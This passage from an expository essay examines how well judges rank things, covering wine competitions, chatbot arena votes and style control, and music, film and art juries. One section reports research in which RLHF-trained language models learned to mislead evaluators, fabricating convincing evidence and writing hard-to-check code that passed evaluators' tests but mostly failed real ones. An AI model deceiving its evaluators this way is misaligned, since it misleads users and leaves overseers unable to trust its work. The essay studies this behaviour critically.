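The match with the coin rules out a small elite that wins Gold half the time, because about 50 wines would then have three or more Golds instead of about six. But the first two columns are hard to tell apart, and with 1,000 wines a standard test would fail to distinguish them more than half the time. In the middle column, the better half of the wines are still 2.6 times as likely to win Gold as the other half. When one wine from each half enters the same competition and only one of them wins Gold, the better wine wins it 74% of the time, which is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 180 points.

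Hodgson's results are good evidence that no group of wines wins Gold reliably, but they do not establish that Golds are pure chance. A Gold is a rare, all-or-nothing result, so converting the judges' scores to medals discards most of the information in them. In the middle column, the correlation between a wine's results in two competitions is 0.02.

Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, called the idea that everything is chance "hogwash" and said that his contest chose skilled judges. Joe Roberts, a wine educator, objected more specifically in the same Los Angeles Times article that competitions differ in how well they are run and how skilled their judges are, so a meaningful medal from a good competition can look random when pooled with medals from all the others.

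Roberts's objection is valid. If one competition judged perfectly and the other twelve awarded medals at random, its Golds would still be unrelated to the Golds elsewhere. The same would happen if each competition judged consistently but rewarded a different style of wine. Different thresholds alone, however, cannot explain the result. If all competitions scored wines alike and differed only in their threshold for Gold, every wine that won Gold at a strict competition would also win Gold at a lenient one, and the medals would be strongly related.

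None of this shows whether the winning wines are better by some outside standard. Price is one possible standard, and De Nicolò and Dubois cite a finding that medal winners in French competitions sell for 13% more. But buyers can see the medal on the bottle, so the medal itself may raise the price.

### Judges who do better than chance

Other studies find that most judges do considerably better than guessing. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) examined four tastings that included hidden replicates of the same wine. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and about two thirds within two ranks, closer than chance would likely produce. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) tested whether judges agreed with one another. Among 54 judges who rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition, most gave ratings that correlated strongly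 with other judges' ratings, but about 10% gave ratings indistinguishable from random scores.

Bodington reports that correlations between pairs of judges were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7 in 2019 data from the California State Fair. If scores follow a bell curve, two such judges would put a random pair of wines in the same order about 60% to 75% of the time. These figures cover all the wines in a flight, including the poor ones, so agreement on the best wines is probably lower.

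Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed that judges should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa to count as experts. Weighted kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect repetition, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In both the State Fair study and an Australian study that also used hidden duplicates, fewer than 30% of judges met this standard.

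The Australian study was the larger of the two. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawell and Godden, 2008) reports scores collected over 15 years from 571 people, mostly winemakers, on an advanced tasting course. Two thirds gave significantly related scores to duplicate samples of red wines, but only half did so for whites. Combining three tasters' scores made the results more consistent for reds, but the benefit for whites was less clear.

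Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters may have used the color of red wines as a cue to quality. The cue is useful because color intensity tends to go with flavor. But judges who simply rewarded dark wines would also be highly consistent, both individually and as a panel. Repeat tastings of the same wine therefore detect independent errors but reveal little about a bias the judges share.

Judges can also be consistent because they are cautious. Pucilowski warns that judges who give only Bronze and Silver always seem to agree. *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics* (Cao and Stokes, 2010) helps explain why by separating a judge's bias (scoring all wines too high or too low), discrimination, and variation (random scatter in the judge's scores).

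Suppose one judge's scores rise by a full point for each point of true quality and scatter by 3.6 points when the judge tastes the same wine again, while a second judge's scores rise by half a point and scatter by 1.8. The second judge looks twice as consistent, but both judges put any two wines in the right order equally often, because accuracy depends on the ratio of how much scores rise with quality to how much they scatter. This ratio corresponds to γ in the formula for pairwise votes. Its two parts can be estimated separately from repeated scores, but not from votes. Gawell and Godden checked whether their tasters seemed consistent only because they used a narrow range of scores, and found that most were consistent while giving different wines widely different scores.

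Bottled water is a useful comparison because most people would expect waters to differ very little. In *Judging reliability at wine and water competitions*, Berg, Mascha and Capehart (2022) studied an annual international competition for bottled waters. Its judges generally agreed more than chance would predict, and at best about as much as the judges at some wine competitions. Berg and colleagues conclude that people can perceive differences between fine waters, but that these are less pronounced than the differences between fine wines, and that standards for judging water are less established. They also summarize earlier studies, which found that wine judges agree with each other less than experts in other fields do.

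Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that wine judges lack the training in sensory perception needed to give repeatable scores. If she is right, some of the disagreement comes from how competitions choose judges, and better-trained panels could tell more of the top wines apart. But Gawell and Godden's tasters were taking an advanced course, and many were still inconsistent on white wines.

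### What better scoring can recover

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules rather than the judges' palates. At the Citadelles du Vin, red-wine juries' average raw scores ranged from 81.4 to 91.0. Each jury rated at least 12 wines, and if the wines had been assigned at random, its average would usually have been within about a point of the overall average of 87.1. The lowest average was almost six points below that, so that jury either was unusually strict or received a weak group of wines.

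De Nicolò and Dubois propose rescaling every judge's scores to the same average and spread. This removes differences in strictness and leaves each judge's order unchanged. With medals for the top quarter of wines, it would have replaced 8 of the 31 winning whites. But rescaling treats every jury's wines as equally good on average, so a good wine in a strong group loses points. Pairwise votes would not solve this, because the Bradley–Terry model has no comparisons to link two groups if no judge tastes wines from both.

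De Nicolò and Dubois also calculated how far apart two wines' average scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant. With five judges, the gap had to be about 2 points on average, ranging from 1.4 to 2.7 across juries. By the same standard, a panel of four judges with the scatter that Hodgson measured would need a gap of about 5 points, the full width of a medal range under the international rules. De Nicolò and Dubois rescaled the scores first, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both are large compared with the fractions of a point that can decide a medal.

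Their remedy is to group the wines into classes as wide as the smallest significant difference. Compared with awarding Gold to the top 5%, this cut the number of Golds from 6 to 1 among the whites and from 17 to 6 among the reds. But fixed classes still separate some wines whose scores are not significantly different. De Nicolò and Dubois give 91 and 89.5 points as an example of two such scores, and classes two points wide, counted from zero, would put a boundary between them at 90.

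Adding judges would help more than setting new boundaries. If scores varied as much as Hodgson found and judges' errors were fully independent, confirming a two-point difference between two wines at 95% confidence and 80% power would take about 51 judges who score both wines, or about 84 who only say which they prefer.

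## When votes follow style instead of capability

Adding judges does not remove the errors that they share, and people who compare AI answers share several preferences that have little to do with correctness. On average they favor long answers, bold text and lists, and a friendly tone. A second term in the vote model can represent these preferences:

log-odds that A beats B = γ × (capability of A − capability of B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

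Here γ is again the raters' discrimination, and β (beta) measures how strongly they reward a difference in style. The rating gap in Elo points is 174 times the sum of the two terms.

### How style reverses an order

In the series of six systems described earlier, capability rises by equal steps, but raters see each step as half as large as the one before. Suppose the stronger system in each pair also writes more plainly and loses 30 points for it.

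| Systems compared | Gap due to capability | Gap after the style penalty | Stronger system wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 200 | 170 | 72.7% |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 70 | 59.9% |
| 3 and 4 | 50 | 20 | 52.9% |
| 4 and 5 | 25 | −5 | 49.3% |
| 5 and 6 | 12.5 | −17.5 | 47.5% |

Raters care about style as much in the last row as in the first. The order reverses because the capability part has shrunk below 30 points. If γ falls to zero, the ratings rank the systems by style alone. If each system's style is constant, this ranking can still have wide, stable gaps and fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

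When style puts the weaker system ahead, more votes make the wrong order look more certain. Suppose system A gains 10 points over system B from capability but loses 30 from style. A then trails by 20 points, and B, the weaker system, wins 53% of votes. After 101 decisive votes, A still has a 28% chance of being ahead by luck. That chance falls to 3% after 1,001 votes and practically zero after 10,001. With about 2,400 decisive votes, B's lead would usually be statistically significant on a standard test.

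How well a leaderboard orders systems by capability depends on how much capability and style each contribute to the spread of ratings. If the two are unrelated, follow bell curves and contribute equally, the ratings put 75% of pairs in the right order. This falls to 58% if the spread due to style is four times the spread due to capability, and to 50% if γ is zero.

### Why training on votes widens the style gap

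Those percentages apply when style and capability are unrelated, but a developer that can build a more capable system can often make it write better too. If style and capability have a correlation of 0.5, raters who respond only to style will still prefer the more capable system in two thirds of pairs. A ranking can therefore keep much of its correlation with capability even when no rater can check the answers.

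Style stops being a useful clue to capability when weaker systems can copy it. Suppose γ, which measures how strongly raters' votes respond to capability, falls from 1 to 0.25 as systems improve. A capability gain that used to add 40 points to a rating now adds 10, while a formatting change that added 30 points still adds 30. A developer who wants a higher rating therefore has more reason to work on formatting. Training can also push a system toward style without anyone intending it. Many developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then train their system to score well on it. If voters favor longer answers, an accurate reward model will too, and training will push the system to write them.

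In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the arena, where it took second place. Goedecke writes in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that this version seemed tuned to write very long answers full of emoji, and that the version Meta released to the public ranked only 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform's operators called the first version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The two versions may also have differed in capability, so style may not account for the whole 30-place drop.

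*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic test. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people then compared the chatbots and voted. Each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. Measured against a fixed reference, NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model, eight of the ten chatbots gained rating points. The median gain was 28 points, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. The chatbots' scores on 12 capability benchmarks barely changed, with the median change closing 2% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. The chatbots with the largest rating gains were not the ones with the largest benchmark gains.

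The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. Its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind. Some of this was probably a real improvement, because many of its earlier answers were too short to be much use. Length doesn't explain every result. The chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra shortened its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place, and another gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. No agent trained for three more days without votes, so the experiment can't isolate what the votes contributed.

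### How style control works

Style control tries to estimate the effects of style and capability on votes separately. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, introduced it to Chatbot Arena with four measures of style: an answer's length in tokens and its number of headers, lists and bold passages.

For each vote, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers on each measure and divides it by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02). LMSYS then rescales the results so that one unit is a standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers. It adds these numbers to the Bradley–Terry fit as covariates, which are extra variables that help predict the vote. The fit estimates a coefficient, β, for each measure and a rating for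 each model.

The fit can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the length of the model's answers varies between requests. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. The remaining rating estimates how the model would fare if both answers had the same length and formatting.

When LMSYS controlled for style, the coefficient for length was 0.249, or about 43 Elo points for each standard deviation. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, it leads by 70 points. If A's answers are also one standard deviation longer on average, style control reduces that lead to 27 points. With that lead, A would be expected to win 54% of votes between answers of equal length. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were worth only 3 to 5 points each.

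Controlling for style left the top model in place but moved several others. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control has been the default view of the leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

### What later votes show

The same platform, by then called LMArena, repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and tone added. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. After the analysis controlled for which models wrote the answers and for the other measures of style, tone had only small coefficients, from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones. Emoji had almost no effect.

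Huang and colleagues used LMSYS's four measures in both rounds of their arena, so the coefficients can be compared:

| Difference in | LMSYS, 2024 | LMArena, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

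The two newer columns rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes, so part of the variation is noise. But the coefficient for lists is clearly higher in both rounds than on the older platform, so none of these numbers should be treated as a constant of human taste. Arena also noticed that style affected votes differently on its leaderboard for models that search the web, and in August 2025 it returned that leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model.

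The raw effect of length is large. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the training-data supplier Scale AI, describes votes collected in the company's chat application, which occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask the user to compare the current model's next answer with one from a rival. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With controls for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat took the lead. The report gives no numerical style coefficients. Users also tended to prefer the answer that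 took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they may have associated the wait with more careful thought.

Style may matter most when two models are close. Liu (2026) tried to predict the winner of each of 98,000 votes released by LMArena from 11 surface features, such as word count and number of paragraphs. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, the predictor ranked the winner higher 66% of the time. This fell to 58.5% when the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, but predictions based only on which models were competing did worse on those pairs, at 53%.

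The figures don't fully support Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard "has become a beauty pageant". Liu selected the close pairs because the models had similar win rates, so knowing which models were competing could do little to predict the votes. Style could vary from one answer to the next, but so could correctness, which Liu did not measure. The analysis shows that style still predicts some votes between evenly rated models, but 58.5% is not far above chance.

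Not all raters prefer longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 votes by 102 researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and could look up the sources cited. Longer answers had no significant advantage. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a greater variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Two of four AI judges that compared the same answers strongly preferred the longer one, and telling the judges to disregard length changed few of their decisions. The researchers may have differed from the public because they had expertise and access to the sources. But they also compared a narrower range of answers, because both models in each pair worked from the same retrieved documents.

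### What style control misses

Style control removes only the effects of features that someone has measured. If two models write answers of the same length and layout, but one sounds more confident and gains 15 points because raters prefer that, adjusting for length and layout won't remove those points. Flattery is just as hard to measure. Liu included a flattery score and found no significant effect, but a score based on surface text would miss subtler flattery, such as agreeing with the user's mistaken premise.

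The list of style features has no natural end. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, measured habits that readers associate with machine writing, including stock phrases, repeated openings and paragraphs of uniform length. They ranked 18 models by a weighted total, then tried 500 random sets of weights, none of which reproduced the full order. Anyone controlling for these habits would have to choose which ones to count, and the adjusted ranking could depend on that choice.

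A style feature's coefficient can also include the effect of a correlated feature left out of the fit. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Similarly, if confident answers are also longer, the coefficient for length will include some of the effect of confidence. A model whose answers are long but hesitant would then lose points for confidence they don't express.

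Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found this kind of overlap in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When the fit included only the five formatting measures, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 11% when they added length and several measures of language. Varied vocabulary, which the standard controls leave out, had the strongest positive association in the full fit, at 17%. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the rankings.

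### What style control removes

Length and layout can also be part of a good answer. Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points, and 40 of those points come from numbered steps that make A's instructions easier to follow. Controlling for lists could remove all 40. The vote data would look the same if the numbered steps had impressed raters without helping anyone.

Style can be hard to separate from substance. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. Scale AI's control for loading time raises the same problem. It lowered the ranks of models that reason at length before answering, even though those models won more often on difficult requests. Tone can also reflect substance. One of LMArena's examples of a "very negative" answer correctly calls the user's question nonsense. The user had asked when Egypt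 was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

One way to test the adjustment is to check whether it brings the ratings closer to results that do not depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the 38 models in both, the correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Controlling for formatting also lowered the correlation with all six other benchmarks they used. All these differences could be due to chance, so the results do not establish that style control does harm, but they also do not support the claim that adjusted ratings measure capability better.

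The comparison leaves out some of the models that moved furthest. On the public Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Neither model was among the 38, so the comparison can't show whether these shifts made the ranking more accurate, though they may look like a correction to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead.

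In Huang and colleagues' first round, style control made the ratings of one important pair match the benchmarks less well. NVIDIA's chat version of the base model was clearly stronger than the best agent-trained chatbot, which had closed 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. The raw ratings put NVIDIA's version ahead, at 1,182 to 1,161, but after style control the two were level, at 1,094 and 1,095. Across the ten agent-trained chatbots, style control barely changed the correlation between ratings and benchmarks, which was 0.73 before and 0.72 after.

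Vote records alone can't show how much of the style effect is bias. Measuring that would take an experiment in which raters see the same content in different formats. LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending such an experiment in September 2026.

### When persuasive answers hide errors

The vote model treats style and discrimination as separate, but some stylistic features make errors harder to notice. They raise the style term and lower γ at the same time.

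*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with models that are small by current standards. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgments. In one test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming test, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

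Wen and colleagues trained the models on three signals and measured evaluators' errors before and after the training. The first reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and the second from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
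| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the second row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They used the full three minutes both before and after training and wrote slightly more test cases for the later programs, so they had not become careless. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, contradicted themselves less and wrote programs that were harder to read. One program passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

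When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. This shows that the reward signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between two. Comparing two answers might reveal some errors, but not necessarily when both are wrong and persuasive.

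AI judges have a similar weakness. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes tests in which language models answered a question and then read a rebuttal. Rebuttals with more reasoning changed more answers, whether or not the reasoning was correct. A casually confident rebuttal with little reasoning changed 84.5% of answers, including many that had been right. The models gave up correct answers less readily than incorrect ones, so substance had some effect.

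Newer experiments suggest that people can also rely on an adviser's good record instead of checking the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers became more persuasive after a run of helpful advice, but human advisers did not. Being right helped human advisers more clearly than it helped AI advisers. Arenas hide the models' names until the vote, so reputation should matter little, but a model could still earn trust early in a long conversation.

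### The case for counting style

Many users have good reasons to care about style. Someone who asks for a birthday message or a politer version of an email mostly wants help with style. Layout can also help people understand factual material. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned.

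Benchmarks can miss qualities that voters notice. The chatbot that scored highest on a mathematics competition in Huang and colleagues' first round placed eighth of ten among voters. Those who marked it down were reacting to a real defect, because the chatbot reasoned at such length that it sometimes ran out of space before writing an answer, and the arena had to force one.

Evidence also suggests that style is the smaller part of what arena users value. In a study of demand based on arena data, the economist Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence. The share is 71% for coding.

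On this view, β measures a legitimate taste, and the raw rating suits a company that wants its customers to enjoy a chatbot, though it can be the wrong measure for one that needs correct code. Goedecke argues that people who compare answers out of curiosity may reward a long, chatty one, but people with a program to debug will choose whichever model helps them fix it fastest. The French votes are loosely consistent with this idea. In the fit with formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% after a single exchange but by only 7% in longer conversations. However, users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

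The argument from taste also does not apply to raters who want the correct answer but choose the wrong one. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct judgments, so evaluators who approved persuasive errors were mistaken by their own standards.

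## Art and music juries: what agreement among judges shows

Wen and colleagues could show that their evaluators were wrong because every question had a correct answer. A piano competition has no correct answer, so when a jury ranks one finalist above another, the only evidence that it chose well is that other people agree, at the time or later.

Agreement among jurors is weak evidence that they are judging quality, because it can come from a shared bias as easily as from a shared perception of quality. Suppose half the variation in each juror's scores is unique to that juror and the other half is shared by all jurors. Two jurors' scores then correlate at 0.5, and the average scores of two separate ten-person juries correlate at 0.91. Both figures are the same whether the shared half reflects the quality of the playing, a liking for dramatic gestures or a mixture. If it is an even mixture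 of quality and an unrelated bias, the jury's average correlates with quality at only 0.67, and an unlimited number of jurors would raise that to just 0.71.

Researchers can learn more by checking whether scores depend on an irrelevant factor, such as the order of performance. They can also hide a cue from the judges, compare judges with different backgrounds, or wait to see which works endure.

### The luck of the draw

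The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium provides a natural experiment. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, describe how its twelve piano finalists play over six evenings, two per evening. The organizers draw the order at random before the first round and keep it until the end, so late players should be no better on average than early ones. Yet in the 11 piano contests from 1952 to 1991, late players took more of the top places:

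| Final rank | Played on days 1–3 | Played on days 4–6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 16 | 28 |
| 5–8 | 27 | 17 |
| 9–12 | 23 | 21 |

If order made no difference, a split of the top places at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flores and Ginsburgh, 1996) also found a statistically significant effect of the day of performance, especially for piano. This may be because jurors must enter their grades each evening and cannot revise them after hearing the remaining finalists.

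Ginsburgh and Weyers's conclusion that the finalists "seem to be randomly ranked" is stronger than the table supports. If finalists in the same group of four count as tied, a late player outranks an early one about 57% of the time, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 50 points. That is a sizable advantage between closely matched pianists, but most of the ranking remains unexplained and could reflect ability, other biases or both.

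Pianists who rank high have more successful careers afterwards, either because they play better or because the rank itself helps their careers. Ginsburgh and Van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, separated the two explanations by using the randomly drawn order of performance, which affects a pianist's rank but not their ability. An earlier version, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), reports that high scores do affect later success. A winner's successful career is therefore poor evidence that the jury was right, because the jury's ranking helped to cause it.

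### Picking winners with the sound off

In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay showed people six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten classical music competitions and asked them to guess who had won. Most participants said sound mattered most, but they did best with silent video. In *When eyes outvote ears*, Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) summarize these experiments and add their own, with longer clips from four violin competitions. In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated Tsay's test with nearly the same clips, then with different ones.

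| Experiment | Silent video | Sound only | Video with sound | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsay, novices | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| Tsay, professional musicians | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and runner-up, new clips | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% | 50% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and an early loser | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% | 50% |
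| Vogt and colleagues, violinists | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

A correct answer here means picking the jury's winner, so the silent-video results show that something visible correlated with the juries' decisions. In another of Tsay's experiments, people picked 48.8% of winners from moving outlines alone, which suggests that movement was the main clue. The performers' movements may have swayed the juries. But better players may also move more expressively, in which case a jury judging by sound alone would have chosen the same winners.

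When the gap in playing was wide, sound became more useful than video for identifying the winner. Listeners picked the winner over a contestant who lost early 68.4% of the time, while people who watched silent video did no better than guessing. This fits the idea that style matters most when capability is close. But closeness alone did not produce the effect, because viewers of silent video also failed to tell winners from runners-up in new clips.

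Adding participants cannot make up for the small number of competitions. If all viewers shared one taste in gestures, unrelated to the juries' decisions, they would still pick the winner in at least two of four competitions 41% of the time, and in at least five of ten 21% of the time. Real viewers' tastes vary more, but a partly shared taste can still match a few juries' decisions by chance.

Expertise may reduce the influence of sight. In *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators’ musical experience…*, Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) tested 301 people on Japanese brass band contests, with each set of three bands playing the same piece. Musicians from other fields did best with silent video, but brass band musicians did not. Samma and colleagues suggest that trained listening protected the band musicians from being swayed by sight. But according to Vogt and colleagues,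 the band musicians were no better than chance with sound either, so they may have lost the visual clue without gaining a better one.

### Juries and audiences

Some competitions let the audience vote for a favorite among the finalists. *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) compared audience and jury choices in 370 classical music contests held between 1979 and 2021. The audience's favorite was also the jury's winner 38% of the time, compared with roughly 20% expected by chance, given an average of 5.4 finalists. Two thirds of audience favorites came first or second with the jury, but the jury left almost 14% unranked.

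Juries and audiences also differed in whom they rewarded. Women made up 40% of finalists and won 37% of audience prizes, but only 33% of first prizes. Musicians from the host country made up 19% of finalists and won 21% of audience prizes, but only 11% of first prizes. Both jury gaps remained after Asmat and colleagues adjusted for experience and past wins. This looks like jury bias, but the host-country gap may also arise because weaker foreign musicians don't travel to competitions, which would make the foreign finalists stronger on average.

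Asmat and colleagues then found that audience favorites were 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points more likely than other finalists to win a later competition, while the jury's winners had no such advantage. The audience effect is only marginally significant, and the best first-prize winners may stop competing because they no longer need to. Other juries also decide the later competitions, so this test compares one set of opinions with another.

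Audiences can be more biased than juries. Asmat and colleagues cite a study of national song contests in which performance order affected both experts and television voters, but the voters more. A jury can therefore be better than an audience at ignoring order and still share a preference that the audience lacks.

### Prizes and later reputation

An award decision can be checked later against the opinions of judges who took no part in it. Ginsburgh and Weyers compared the winners of the Oscar for best picture from 1929 to 1995 with 15 lists of the greatest films, most of them from the late 1990s. In 31 of 66 years, a losing nominee appeared on more of the lists than the winner. For example, *Citizen Kane* lost to *How Green Was My Valley* but later appeared on 14 of the lists, while the winner appeared on one.

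Ginsburgh and Weyers take this as evidence that winners are often no better than other nominees, and suggest honoring the whole shortlist without ranking it. But they compare each winner with the best of several losers, which is a hard test to pass. The winner had more list appearances than any other nominee in 26 of the years, and tied for the most in nine. Choosing nominees at random would have picked the outright leader in at most about 13 years. The Academy therefore did at least twice as well as chance, although winning an Oscar may itself have helped some films onto the lists.

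Shortlists have their own failures. In 25 separate years, the film that appeared on the most lists was not nominated. One of these films is *Vertigo*, which is on all 15 lists.

The Booker Prize for fiction did worse on a similar check. Ginsburgh and Weyers report how many new editions each novel shortlisted from 1969 to 1981 had between 11 and 20 years later. The winner had the most editions in three of the 13 years and tied for the most in two. Random picks from the same shortlists would have led outright in about two of the 13 years, so the result is close to chance. Editions are a crude measure because one edition can sell far more copies than another.

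Neither check measures quality directly. Later critics may share the tastes of earlier ones, and fashions change. Lasting reputation is most useful as evidence against a bias specific to one occasion, such as a studio's publicity campaign or the order in which finalists play.

### "Which do you like?" and "which is better?"

Some studies of art use works whose origin is known, even though their quality is a matter of opinion. *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (Hawley-Dolan and Winner, 2011) paired 30 paintings by abstract expressionists with similar-looking ones by children, apes, monkeys and elephants. The participants were 72 undergraduates, 32 of them art students, according to Pacific Standard's *A Chimp Couldn’t Have Created That Painting*. They said which painting in each pair they liked more and which they thought was the better work of art. The first ten pairs had no labels. The other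 20 were labeled, but half of them had the labels reversed, so the artist's painting was marked as the work of a child or an animal.

Participants favored the artists' paintings on both questions, even with the labels reversed, so prestige can't explain the result. Art students liked the artists' paintings more often than other students did, but the two groups gave similar answers about which work was better.

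*What Gaze Fixation and Pupil Dilation Can Tell Us About Perceived Differences* (Alvarez, Winner and colleagues, 2015), a smaller follow-up, found a sharper difference between the questions. Psychology students viewed 12 of the pairs, and a technical fault left spoken answers from 25 of them. These students chose the artists' works above chance when asked which was better, but not when asked which they preferred. A person can recognize skill in a work without enjoying it more, so the wording of the question can change how closely votes follow skill.

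### Writing by people and by machines

Comparisons of human and AI writing also combine a question that has a correct answer (whether a person or an AI wrote the text) with one that does not (which text people prefer). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to identify AI-written personal profiles and were right 50% to 52% of the time. With poems, readers were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

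If readers had been guessing about the poems, they would have been right about half the time. They scored reliably lower, which suggests that they noticed a difference and misread it, perhaps by assuming that a human wrote the more pleasing poem.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. The writers had graduate training in creative writing or were working towards it. Judges then compared the texts without being told who wrote them. When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human text 82.7% of the time. After the models had further training on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI text 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred the AI text in both cases.

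The experts' change of mind has at least two possible explanations. The extra training may have improved the writing, or it may have removed habits that experts associate with machines. Such habits remain visible when the source is hidden, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that people who use language models for writing every day identify AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy.

Experts also agreed with one another more than general readers did. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 expert and 516 general readers. Agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If AI and human texts were equally popular overall, two experts would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on 54%. The experts may perceive quality more clearly, or their similar training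 may have given them similar tastes.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, favor an explanation based on taste. They analyzed 1,471 stories and the preferences of 101 readers and found two main groups of readers. One group, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how the emotional tone changed.

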